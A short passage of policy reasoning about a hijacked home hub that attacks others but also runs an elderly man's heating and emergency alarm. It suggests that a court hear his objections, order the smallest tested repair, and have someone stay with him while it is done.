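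The remaining hard case is a device that harms others but that its owner can't safely take offline, such as a hijacked hub that also runs an elderly man's heating and emergency alarm. If he refuses the fix, a court could hear his reasons and then order the smallest tested repair that stops the attack. Someone should be with him during the repair in case the heating or the alarm stops working.
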